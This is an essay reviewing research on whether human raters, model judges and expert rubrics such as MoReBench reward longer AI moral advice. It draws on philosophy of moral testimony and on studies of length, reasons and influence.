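None of this shows that the advice is better. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues list as a limitation that their raters judged the substance and the writing together. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, so he sees no reason to trust the average crowd worker over Appiah. Matching the lengths doesn't answer this objection, because a hurried reader can misjudge two short answers as easily as two long ones.

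There is some evidence that raters notice the substance. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of laypeople to analyse moral scenarios by identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and saying what else they would want to know. Other laypeople then compared the analyses in pairs. The researchers used the best human analysis of each scenario, which put the models at a disadvantage.

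Four of the six models beat the human analyses at identifying what was morally relevant in twelve scenarios from published research. GPT-4o did best, with an estimated chance of about 58% of winning a comparison. The researchers then wrote twelve new scenarios that included irrelevant details and avoided loaded words that would give away what mattered. On these, no model was significantly better than the laypeople at this, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of winning fell from about 53% to 41%.

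Kilov and colleagues collected the models' answers in the same way both times. If raters had preferred those answers only for their style or length, the models should have kept their lead. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios, the human writers and most of the raters changed between the experiments, and the researchers say that differences in style may have influenced the results. Still, the reversal is hard to explain unless raters were paying at least some attention to the content of the analyses.

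The same result limits what the columnist studies can show about AI advice in general. People who write to an advice column have usually identified their problem and left out most irrelevant details. Someone who types a long, confused account of a family argument into a chatbot has done neither, and the models Kilov and colleagues tested were weakest when they had to do this themselves.

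## The view that a longer moral answer is often a better one

A rater who prefers the longer of two moral answers may be right to do so. Good advice about the father's illness should mention what the sister stands to lose, weigh it against the father's wishes and give reasons that the person asking can assess, all of which takes words. The elaborated answer has about 30 words on the sister's interest in spending time with her father and another 30 on the possibility that the illness is hereditary.

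If longer answers usually contain more of this material, then raters who prefer them are responding to quality, and length is a mediator rather than a confound. There might be almost no length bias even if raters nearly always chose the longer answer.

### Why a verdict is not enough

The philosophical case for this view comes from work on moral testimony, which is one person telling another that an act is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls such testimony "pure" when it comes without reasons. Sliwa, in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, discusses Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers find this troubling, though they would not object if she relied on a friend's word about tax.

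Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but does not understand why. Hills defines this understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why they should not tell their sister yet can:

- follow another person's explanation, and explain it in their own words
- work out the verdict from the reason (the illness is the father's), and the reason from the verdict
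- do the same for similar cases, such as a friend's secret pregnancy.

Hills values moral understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but in Hills's view the action has no moral worth. By this standard, "don't tell her" would be incomplete advice even if correct.

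Some philosophers think a bare verdict can be enough. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should accept women's word that certain men are sexist even when he cannot see why. Hills agrees that some people would do better to follow instructions than to rely on their own judgement. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with trusting moral testimony as such, and thinks some cases are troubling because the question is controversial, so nobody can expect to find a reliable person to ask.

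Someone who asks a chatbot a controversial question is in that position, so even Hills's critics have grounds for wanting it to give reasons. But those reasons may not help much in checking its answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How many words a reason takes

Hills's argument shows that advice needs reasons, but those reasons can be short. Hills's own example of testimony with a reason is that eating animals is wrong because it supports farming practices that cause too much suffering. The original sentence has 18 words, and the 25-word answer about the father's secret also gives a reason.

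An answer has to be longer if it also explains when a reason would stop applying. The elaborated answer includes the point that the father's wish for secrecy would matter much less if the illness ran in the family. This better prepares a reader to judge the next secret, which might also put somebody at risk. Judging similar cases is one of the abilities on Hills's list, so this is a good argument for length.

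However, a person can read a reason without grasping it. As Jones and Schroeter (2014) explain, Hills accepts that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons but denies that it can pass on understanding, which people usually have to develop through practice. Hills (2019) also distinguishes teaching that gives people second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives them first-hand knowledge. An answer that lists a dozen reasons could leave the asker with only second-hand knowledge of them and no better at judging the next case.

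*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a reply to Hills, objects that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. If that is right, someone who has nursed a dying parent may understand the father's wish in a way that no explanation, however long, could convey.

Sliwa also gives an example of short advice that changes how someone understands their situation. Sara, who has left a demanding job to look after two small children, resents her partner, John, and feels guilty about it. In about 50 words, a friend points out that Sara works all day too, and that John expects emotional labour on top of that. Sliwa argues that this new perspective could change what Sara notices, what she thinks is important and how she feels. A perspective, in Sliwa's sense, filters the facts of a situation and organises the ones that remain. The example is invented,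 so it is not evidence of how often short advice succeeds, but a list of every fact about the household would probably not have helped Sara more.

### Saying enough and no more

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described rules that cooperative speakers normally follow. Under his two maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. For example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Under a separate maxim, speakers should be brief. Padding breaks that maxim, while elaboration beyond what the asker needs breaks the second maxim of quantity.

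Grice had doubts about that second maxim, since surplus information might only waste time, or the maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also noted that surplus information can raise side issues and mislead hearers who assume it has a point. This seems a real danger in moral advice. If an adviser mentions that the sister lives abroad, the asker will probably assume that the distance matters to whether she should know. Surplus considerations can therefore do more harm than padding, which mostly wastes the reader's time.

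Under Grice's maxims, the amount of information an answer should give depends on the purpose of the exchange, so a short answer is not always better. If, as Hills thinks, the asker needs to understand the verdict, then an adviser who gives only the verdict has provided too little information.

The right length for an answer also depends on the stage of the conversation. A chatbot can give a short answer first because the user can ask for more. A columnist gets only one reply, so that reply has to cover the questions a reader is likely to ask. The same is true when raters see only a single answer from a model. People might therefore reasonably prefer longer answers in a rating study than in a chat.

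### Picking out what matters

An adviser who lists every consideration has not yet worked out which ones matter. Kilov and colleagues designed their second experiment to test whether models can identify the relevant considerations, because they thought published moral scenarios made this much easier. The writers of such scenarios leave out irrelevant details and use loaded words such as "steal", and readers assume, as Grice would predict, that the details left in are relevant.

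In one of the new scenarios, a terminally ill woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off. The text also mentions her blue hair, the cold weather and the white walls. In another, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a possible foster home and meets three thin children in worn clothes, who try to hug him. The text doesn't emphasize the most important facts, which have nothing to do with the cat.

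The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the laypeople on each task.

| Task | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying morally relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing the features | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
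| Saying what else to find out | 4 better | 1 better |

On the published scenarios, the models beat the laypeople most often at identifying relevant features and noticing what information was missing, tasks where mentioning more things can help. They seldom did better at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. When the scenarios contained irrelevant details, most of the models' advantage in identifying features and missing information disappeared. This is evidence against assuming that a broader answer reflects better moral judgement, at least for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

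Kilov and colleagues did not measure or match the length of the analyses. They allowed at most five features per analysis, so a model could not win by listing more, but they did not limit how much it wrote about each. They chose the human analyses partly for having the "most extensive and persuasive" justifications, which treats fullness as one sign of quality, as the view would recommend. That choice probably narrowed any gap in length between the human and model analyses, but finding out by how much would require counting the words in the published responses.

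It is also unclear how well the raters recognised good moral reasoning. For the second experiment, the researchers added analyses by professional moral philosophers, chosen partly for their depth, and raters did not prefer them to the laypeople's on any task. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or raters may not have noticed that they were better. Raters did not agree very strongly with one another either. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two analyses chose the more popular one, whereas random choices would produce about 62% with roughly ten raters per comparison.

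Few other studies test whether models can pick out what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only one that made a model extract the relevant details from raw information. Fewer than half of the 69 asked models to justify their verdicts.

A full answer may also be a good imitation of moral reasoning. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues describe the "facsimile problem", in which a model may reproduce the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. That form includes naming the people affected and the considerations on each side. Someone who needs advice can still use a good reason from a model that is only imitating, but the form doesn't prove that the reasons are good.

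### Longer explanations and understanding

Hills judges advice by what people can do after hearing it, which ratings do not measure. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, come closer to measuring this by looking at what students wrote after an explanation. They studied 152 students who used GPT-4o mini as a tutor in an undergraduate course on AI, and examined 1,718 replies to students who were still confused after an earlier reply. They counted a student as understanding if the next message said so (for example, "got it") or moved on to a new topic without further signs of confusion.

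Each extra 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds of observed understanding. Starting from the average rate of 11.7%, that would correspond to a drop to about 9.6%. Longer replies were also associated with more continued confusion.

By contrast, replies that contained an analogy, comparison or example were associated with about twice the odds of understanding, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Encouraging or sympathetic language made no detectable difference. Explanations may therefore help because of their content, and the extra words around them may make replies harder to understand.

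This study is correlational and is not about ethics. If the tutor wrote longer replies to harder problems, and those problems were also harder to resolve, the same pattern would appear even if length did no harm. Only 90 of the replies contained an analogy, comparison or example, and a student who changed the subject may have given up. The replies averaged 442 words, much longer than GPT-4's advice in Howe and colleagues' surveys. The result gives reason to doubt that more explanation always produces more understanding, but it cannot show that a 100-word moral answer is worse than a 25-word one.

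### Hard cases

An adviser might add to the short answer that the sister lives abroad, that the father has never liked discussing money, and that attitudes to privacy differ between cultures. These points are new, but they make the answer worse because they don't help the asker decide. A rubric that awards points for each consideration might still score it higher. Defenders of the view can reply that they only claim longer answers are *often* better. Whether that is true depends on how common answers with irrelevant additions are, and Kilov and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested were prone to misjudge relevance when the description was messy.

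Now suppose the adviser expands the elaborated answer to 400 words, all of them relevant, and puts "I would not tell your sister yet" near the end. A hurried reader could mistake an earlier paragraph about the sister's interests for the conclusion and phone her that evening. On Hills's account this is a serious fault, because people who have missed the verdict cannot connect the reasons to it. An adviser might deliberately omit the verdict to make the asker work it out, which would exercise some of the abilities Hills describes, but burying it has no such benefit. The fault is in the order, and the adviser could correct it by moving one sentence to the top without shortening the answer.

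The view has more difficulty with a short answer that gives the decisive reason. Vigani's *Virtuous Construal* discusses the philosopher John McDowell's idea that a virtuous person takes in a whole situation and sees a single fact as the one that matters. On this account, facts that might be reasons for acting in other circumstances are not reasons in this one. If someone who has had four drinks asks whether to drive home because their child is waiting up, a good adviser says no, because they could kill someone. A paragraph weighing the child's disappointment against the danger would make the advice worse, because it would suggest that the disappointment might justify driving.

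The father's secret is less clear-cut. His right to decide may settle the matter, but not if the illness is hereditary. Vigani stresses that the virtuous person has taken in the other facts. Yet a wise adviser who had considered the sister's health and set it aside could write the same 25 words as a careless one who had never thought of it. Extra words can help the asker tell the two apart, which is most useful when the asker knows nothing else about the adviser. Raters who do not know who wrote an answer are in the same position.

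## Whether human readers respond to the length or to the reasons

Someone who reads the elaborated answer about the father's illness might call it excellent advice, disagree with its verdict, and still put off phoning their sister. Researchers have measured all three responses. A rating is how good a reader thinks the advice is. Agreement is whether the reader shares its verdict or accepts its reasons. Influence is a change in what the reader thinks should be done, which researchers measure by asking before and after the advice, or by giving different people opposite advice.

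Length could affect how much advice influences readers without affecting how they rate it, or the reverse. The persuasion experiments behind the idea that readers use length as a shortcut mostly measured influence, while most comparisons of AI and human advice measure ratings.

### GPT-4's slightly longer passages

In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters even with a 600-character limit, while the students' averaged 324, a gap of about 13 words. The researchers varied the line spacing to make the passages in each pair look closer in length.

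They chose not to match the lengths, arguing that users rarely expect a chatbot to meet a word count and that a strict one might have changed GPT-4's usual tone. They recommend that later studies match length more closely, or avoid the problem of style by presenting moral responses in a form other than text, such as illustrations.

For each quality, a participant's score could run from -10 (choosing GPT-4's passage in all ten pairs) to +10 (choosing the student's every time). Averaged over the ten qualities, the median score was -1.40, so the typical participant chose GPT-4's passage only one or two more times than the student's. The effect size, r = -0.64, is large by the usual standards, and the minus sign means that participants favoured GPT-4. But this kind of r mainly reflects how consistently participants favoured one side, and depends less on how strongly they favoured it.

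GPT-4's lead was widest on intelligence, with a median of -3, and it had no lead on compassion. Length could have contributed to this pattern, since in Wood and colleagues' 1985 experiment a longer message made the speaker seem more expert. Better reasoning could also have produced it.

The example printed in the paper, about the robbery at gunpoint, shows how hard it is to separate length from reasons. The student's passage has 46 words and GPT-4's has 58. The student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man, affected him immensely and had bad intentions from the start. GPT-4's passage also gives a reason the student did not, the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. But it includes the phrase "further contributes to the negative consequences of his actions", which adds words but very little content.

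Length probably explains only a small part of GPT-4's lead. Its passages were only 25% longer on average, a far smaller gap than in Goldberg and colleagues' peer review trial. Howe and colleagues also found a preference for GPT-4 in their length-matched survey. And GPT-4's passage was not always the longer one, because the longest student passage had 560 characters and GPT-4's longest had 467. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether GPT-4 did worse in pairs where the student wrote more, although ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion.

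Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly on moral wrongs, such as punching a boy in the face, than on breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its moral verdicts in a more impartial and nuanced way than the students did. If so, raters were responding to the reasons. However, this explanation depends on the difference in length between GPT-4's answers and the students' being similar for both kinds of wrong.

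The participants' own explanations also don't show whether they responded to the length or to the reasons. Length and word choice were each mentioned by 70% of participants, and the variety of reasons by only about 40%. Participants were also describing how the passages differed, not why they had preferred one.

Participants also explained their guesses in their own words, and two assistants sorted the comments into themes, including length. The assistants agreed well enough on only one theme, that the computer's passages were more rational and less emotional. About 68% of participants made such a comment at least once.

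The reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, appeared in Scientific Reports in November 2025. Its title attributes the high ratings to style, but its abstract only summarises the original experiment and does not mention length. Style is a separate explanation from length, since an editor could make GPT-4's passage on the robbery plainer without shortening it, for example by replacing "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm" with an equally long phrase in everyday words. To test whether raters prefer the formal wording, researchers could rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the students' style, keeping the lengths the same.

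### Length as a clue to authorship

Length has a much clearer effect on who readers think wrote an answer. The best evidence comes from Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, the journal version of the study of GPT-3.5 models that they released in 2024. They used sixty scenarios of three kinds:

- non-moral choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer
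- impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one
- personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Thirty people and two models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for each scenario. New participants then each read about 45 of these answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, earning a small bonus when they were right. They also said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

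Participants correctly identified whether an answer came from a human or an AI 64% of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71% of the time when they came from davinci-003. They were much more likely to attribute short answers to humans and long ones to AI. The effect of length on these guesses was 1.25 standard deviations in the davinci-002 set and 1.8 in the davinci-003 set, where 0.8 counts as large. However, length did not predict whether participants agreed with an answer.

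For example, one of davinci-003's answers takes 90 words to explain why a driver should not leave a man who needs help by the roadside in order to protect the car's leather upholstery. Most of those words repeat that the man's life matters more than the car. The repetition may well make readers suspect that a machine wrote the answer, but few readers will disagree with the answer because it is long-winded. Its length might have mattered more if they had rated how well it was written.

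The paper's abstract lists length among the cues that "influenced both detection and agreement", but the main text reports that length had no detectable effect on agreement. The main text is more reliable here because it describes the tests. The abstract is right that cost-benefit language, another cue on its list, influenced agreement. Words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement with a justification, and "murder" predicted agreement.

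Wording also helped participants guess the source. They tended to attribute answers containing "additionally" or "reason" to AI. GPT-4's passage about the robbery introduces its second point with "Additionally", so formal wording may also have helped participants in Aharoni and colleagues' study identify the AI's answers.

### Why length may not have predicted agreement

It is surprising that length had no effect on agreement, because participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. If length makes an answer seem AI-written, and seeming AI-written lowers agreement, long answers should have received less agreement than short ones.

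Two effects may have cancelled out. Participants may have agreed less with long answers because they seemed artificial, but also agreed more because those answers gave better reasons or looked more thorough. Alternatively, participants may have decided that answers they disliked came from a machine. Garcia and colleagues did not randomly assign beliefs about authorship, so they cannot tell whether believing that a machine wrote an answer lowered agreement with it or resulted from disagreement.

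The test of length may also have hidden an effect. The AI answers tended to be longer than the human ones, and participants agreed more with the AI answers in the personal dilemmas but more with the human answers in the non-moral scenarios. The test apparently combined all the scenarios, so these opposite patterns would partly cancel out. A clearer test would analyze each kind of scenario separately and compare long and short answers from the same source.

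The two studies also differed in what readers believed about the source and whether they had a reason to look for AI answers. Nearly all of Aharoni and colleagues' participants thought humans had written everything they were rating, so length could make GPT-4's passages look thorough without making them look artificial. Garcia and colleagues told participants that some answers came from AI and paid them to spot these. Neither study covers someone who takes a dilemma to a chatbot, since that person knows the source and has no reason to look for clues to it.

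### Shortening the AI's answers

Garcia and colleagues also had a model rewrite davinci-002's justifications to look more human. They told it to write one sentence or two very short ones, in simple language, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. Each request included three human justifications to imitate. The rewritten justifications were similar to the human ones in length and number of typos. A new group of 77 people evaluated both.

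After the answers were shortened, length no longer helped participants guess the source, although they still did better than chance. They also no longer favoured the AI's answers in personal dilemmas. Shortening the answers seems to have removed the AI's advantage, which appears to contradict the finding that length did not affect agreement.

But the rewriting changed much more than length. Besides fitting everything into about twenty words, the model had to avoid abstract concepts and copy human phrasing. It was told to keep the same ideas, but an answer with several reasons may have lost some of them.

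It is also unclear whether davinci-002's answers, the only ones rewritten, had an advantage for the rewriting to remove. In personal dilemmas, the lean towards AI was statistically significant for davinci-003, at 0.67 standard deviations, but not for davinci-002, at 0.31, or for the rewritten set, at 0.10. The significant difference between sets came from comparing all three at once, so it may be mainly between davinci-003 and the other two. A fairer test would use shortened versions of davinci-003's answers.

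Participants may have leaned towards davinci-003 for reasons that had little to do with its writing. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 was less willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several, and participants often rejected such sacrifices. They would probably have agreed with "No, don't push him" at any length. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the answers by moral position, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the language.

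### Advice with and without an argument

Researchers can learn more about the effect of reasons by varying them directly. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, along with advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Some participants saw only a recommendation, while others also saw a short argument.

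People found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument did not make them more likely to follow it. This was true whether they thought the adviser was ChatGPT or a human. The journal version, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone who has to choose between two terrible options may be relieved to have any recommendation.

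The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's title says that ChatGPT's advice "drives" moral judgments, while the journal title says only that it "can still influence" them.

Krügel and colleagues did not match the advice for length, so the advice with an argument was also longer. This makes the plausibility result ambiguous, because participants might have been impressed by the argument or by the amount of text. The confound matters less for influence, because the added reasons and words together had no detectable effect on participants' judgments. Unless the two had opposite effects, neither can have had much influence in this dilemma.

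### Reasons and padding at the same length

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) later compared reasons with padding directly, in the third of three studies reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

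The 663 participants, all in the UK, first used a 100-point slider to mark what the person in a dilemma should do. They then chatted about other problems with an "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. Finally, they saw its advice on the original dilemma and answered again. The researchers had prepared three versions of that advice, all of which recommended the selfish option.

One version gave plausible reasons, such as the education or technology that the extra $100 could pay for. Another gave no reasons and followed the recommendation with padding, a neutral restatement of the dilemma that the researchers added to make the advice about as long as the other versions. The last version gave absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

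| What followed the recommendation | Average change in participants' answers | Ratings of AdviceAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible reasons | About 10 points towards the selfish option | Highest |
| Restatement of the dilemma | About 7 points towards the selfish option | Middle |
| Absurd reasons | About 7 points away from the selfish option | Lowest |

The 10-point figure is an estimate from the combined averages that Landes and colleagues report for the first two groups. The difference between 10 and 7 was not statistically significant, so plausible reasons may have had a modest extra influence or none.

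Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI's recommendation as long as the advice "seems good enough". On this account, readers check the text for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, move towards the recommendation without weighing the reasons. That would explain why padding worked almost as well as reasons, and why the story about sentient laptops moved people away from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted the laptop result, so they treat it with caution.

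By contrast, participants rated AdviceAI's quality and trustworthiness highest when it gave plausible reasons, and said they were most willing to follow its advice in that case. They also recognised that this version had better reasons than the padded one. The versions were about the same length, so length can't explain the higher ratings, and the reasons are the obvious explanation. This is good evidence that people who rate moral advice do not simply reward the amount of text.

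The study does not rule out an effect of length on ratings. It had no short version with only the recommendation, so it could not test whether the restatement made AdviceAI look better than a single sentence would have. The participants had also already chatted with the adviser they were rating, so their earlier impressions may have affected the scores.

### Were the reasons good enough to matter?

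The finding that reasons added little influence may depend on which reasons Landes and colleagues chose. The plausible reasons came from advice used in their first study, where participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. If the reasons were weak, they were unlikely to persuade many people. Repeating the experiment with the altruistic advice would show whether better reasons have more effect.

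The reasons were also obvious, since participants would already know that $300 is more than $200 and that extra money is useful. The padded version ended by restating that the laptop might sell for $300 online, which reminded participants of the main reason for selling without presenting it as a reason.

The elaborated answer about the father's illness is different because a worried relative may not have considered whether the illness runs in the family. Raising that question could change their decision in a way that repeating the dilemma would not. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues used dilemmas that already stated the main considerations, so they show little about advice that, like the best elaboration, tells people something new.

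### Advice can influence people who rate it poorly

The first two studies by Landes and colleagues suggest that how much advice influences people does not depend much on what they think of the adviser. In the first, 189 people read GPT-4o's advice on six everyday dilemmas, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a fictitious man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his advice influenced their judgments no more than the same advice attributed to ChatGPT. With either label, people who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than people who read altruistic advice.

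In the second study, 490 people first asked AdviceAI for help with other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the model to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless adviser recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from -50 to 50, participants rated the useless adviser's quality at -33 on average, compared with 38 for the helpful one.

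Both groups then read the same prepared advice and answered a dilemma for a second time. The group with the useless adviser changed their answers about as much as the other group. Selfish advice changed answers by 22 points and altruistic advice by 15, even though participants thought less of AdviceAI when it gave selfish advice. Part of this difference may arise because people who already favour the altruistic option have little room to move further towards it.

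The reverse can happen too, as when GPT-5.5's highly rated advice had no detectable effect on donations in Maier and colleagues' study.

Inflated ratings are therefore a problem when comparing AI advice with human advice, but they don't mean that people will act on the longer answer. Bad advice can also still influence readers who rate it poorly. Asking readers whether advice influenced them doesn't solve the problem, since participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues mostly said that the AI had not affected their answers.

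## Whether model judges and expert rubrics reward longer moral answers

Human raters usually give an answer one overall verdict, which makes it hard to tell what they were responding to. A rubric instead lists weighted criteria, such as "considers what the sister could lose", and a judge checks the answer against each one. This should make padding less effective, because repeating a reason doesn't meet a new criterion. But an answer can still score well by mentioning many considerations, whether or not they help the person asking.

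### How MoReBench scores an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind built from 1,000 moral scenarios. In 59% of them, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the rest, an AI system must itself decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, which have 20 to 49 criteria per scenario and 23,018 in total. A second expert reviewed each rubric.

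The scoring has four steps:

1. A model receives a scenario and a request for its reasoning and decision. The request does not mention length.
2. A model judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reads the response and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion.
3. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to -3 (critically detrimental). A response earns the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it, and of a negative criterion by avoiding it.
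4. The weight earned, divided by the total weight of all the criteria (ignoring minus signs), gives a score from 0 to 100.

The formula printed in the paper codes each criterion as 1 or -1 instead of 1 or 0, so scores would run from -1 to 1. Taken literally, it also gives credit for meeting a negative criterion. The paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 100, and its results fit that scale. GPT-5's reasoning satisfied between 52% and 85% of the criteria in each of five categories and scored 61.3. With the printed coding, it would have scored about 0.23.

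MoReBench gives responses credit for avoiding negative criteria, and Chiu and colleagues explain why in an appendix. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with similar rubrics, sets negative scores to zero, so a response that meets no criteria gets the same score as one that meets only negative ones. MoReBench scores them differently, but a blank response would score about 10 because negative criteria carry roughly a tenth of the total weight.

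The judge seems about as reliable as a human expert. Chiu and colleagues compared its verdicts with an expert's on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100. The judge scored 77.2 and a second human expert scored 74.9.

However, the researchers asked for responses of about 500 words for this comparison. In the benchmark itself, final answers average 4,926 characters, or roughly 800 words, and several models average about 6,000 characters. A judge that gave longer answers higher scores could still have done well in the comparison.

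### Why longer answers meet more criteria

Suppose an expert wrote this small rubric for the question about the father's illness:

- says that the father should decide who hears about it (+3)
- asks whether the illness is hereditary (+3)
- considers what the sister could lose by learning late (+2)
- suggests a practical next step (+2)
- advises going behind the father's back (-2)

The short answer meets the first criterion and avoids the last, which earns 5 of the 12 available points, or 42%. The padded answer also scores 42%, because its extra sentences meet no further criteria. The elaborated answer scores 100%. A rubric can therefore score elaboration higher than padding even when the two answers are equally long.

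The rubric has no penalty for irrelevant additions, such as the fact that the sister lives abroad. Each point an answer adds is another chance to match an item on the expert's list, and it can lower the score only if it meets a negative criterion. Fewer than one in ten of MoReBench's criteria are negative.

Chiu and colleagues separately scored reasoning models' thinking traces, which the models write before answering, and their final answers, which users would normally read as advice. Final answers were much longer on average and met more of the criteria. The share met rose from 53% in traces to 69% in final answers for identifying moral considerations and from 50% to 73% for helpfulness, but only from 81% to 85% for avoiding harm. We would expect this pattern if extra text creates opportunities to meet positive criteria. But final answers are also written for a reader, so they may be better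 for reasons other than length.

In one scenario, an AI system must choose between giving away COVID tests and selling them cheaply to fund better ones. In its short trace, Claude Opus 4.1 listed five considerations and said it should provide practical solutions but named none, so the trace failed the criterion on actionable steps. Qwen3-30B's much longer trace met the criterion by suggesting free tests for the poorest people and low prices for everyone else. Claude may have offered similar steps in its final answer, so the trace's low score doesn't mean the advice was poor.

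Repetition alone did not always earn credit from the judge. In a disaster-rescue scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's trace repeated over several paragraphs that the AI is better at coordinating than at moving quickly. The judge still ruled that the trace had not considered other physical factors, such as grip strength. Flash-Lite's traces averaged 3,373 characters and scored 36.6, while gpt-oss-120b's averaged 1,272 characters and scored 50.8. These examples suggest that the judge's rulings depend on content, at least when a criterion is specific.

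### Dividing by length

Chiu and colleagues also report a length-corrected score, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies a model's mean score by 1,000 and divides the result by the mean length of its responses in characters. A model that scores 0.60 with 3,000-character answers would get 0.20, ranking below a model that scores 0.30 with 1,000-character answers, whose score would stay at 0.30.

The printed formula allows negative scores, and with those the correction would raise a bad model's score when it wrote more. A score of -0.30 at 1,000 characters would become -0.10 at 3,000. This cannot happen on the 0-to-100 scale, which has no negative scores.

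Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, a post by the data company Scale AI about the benchmark, describe the correction as penalising "unnecessarily verbose or inefficient reasoning". In fact it penalises all length, necessary or not. The answers about the father's illness show the effect:

| Answer | Length in characters | Score | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 110 | 42 | 379 |
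| Padded | 518 | 42 | 80 |
| Elaborated | 490 | 100 | 204 |

The corrected scores exceed 100 when answers are well under 1,000 characters. The correction ranks the padded answer last, as it should, but also ranks the short answer far ahead of the elaborated one. An answer that doubles in length has to double its uncorrected score to keep the same corrected score, which is impossible if the uncorrected score is already above 50.

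The length correction therefore limits how high a long answer can score. GPT-5's final answers averaged 4,019 characters, so even a perfect 100 would have dropped to 24.9. Claude Opus 4.1 got a corrected score of 28.8 with much shorter answers that met about two-thirds of the weighted criteria.

Chiu and colleagues justify the correction by pointing out that people also have limited time to decide moral questions. That is a reasonable argument for valuing brevity, but it doesn't show that an answer twice as long is worth half as much. Other benchmarks instead estimate the effect of length by regression.

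### Small models, large models and the correction

Larger models usually outperform smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues found that this often did not hold for moral reasoning until they corrected for length. The table shows two models from each of five families, with the larger one first.

| Model | Trace length | Trace score | Trace, corrected | Answer length | Answer score | Answer, corrected |
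|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,895 | 61.3 | 15.7 | 4,019 | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4,492 | 64.0 | 14.2 | 4,802 | 75.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,272 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 2,274 | 65.5 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,898 | 57.1 | 30.1 | 2,069 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,705 | 36.1 | 13.3 | 6,098 | 74.3 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,512 | 41.4 | 16.5 | 6,398 | 75.0 | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,272 | 50.8 | 39.9 | 6,213 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
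| gpt-oss-20b | 2,338 | 57.7 | 24.7 | 5,071 | 71.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3,164 | 69.8 | 22.1 | 5,995 | 77.6 | 12.9 |
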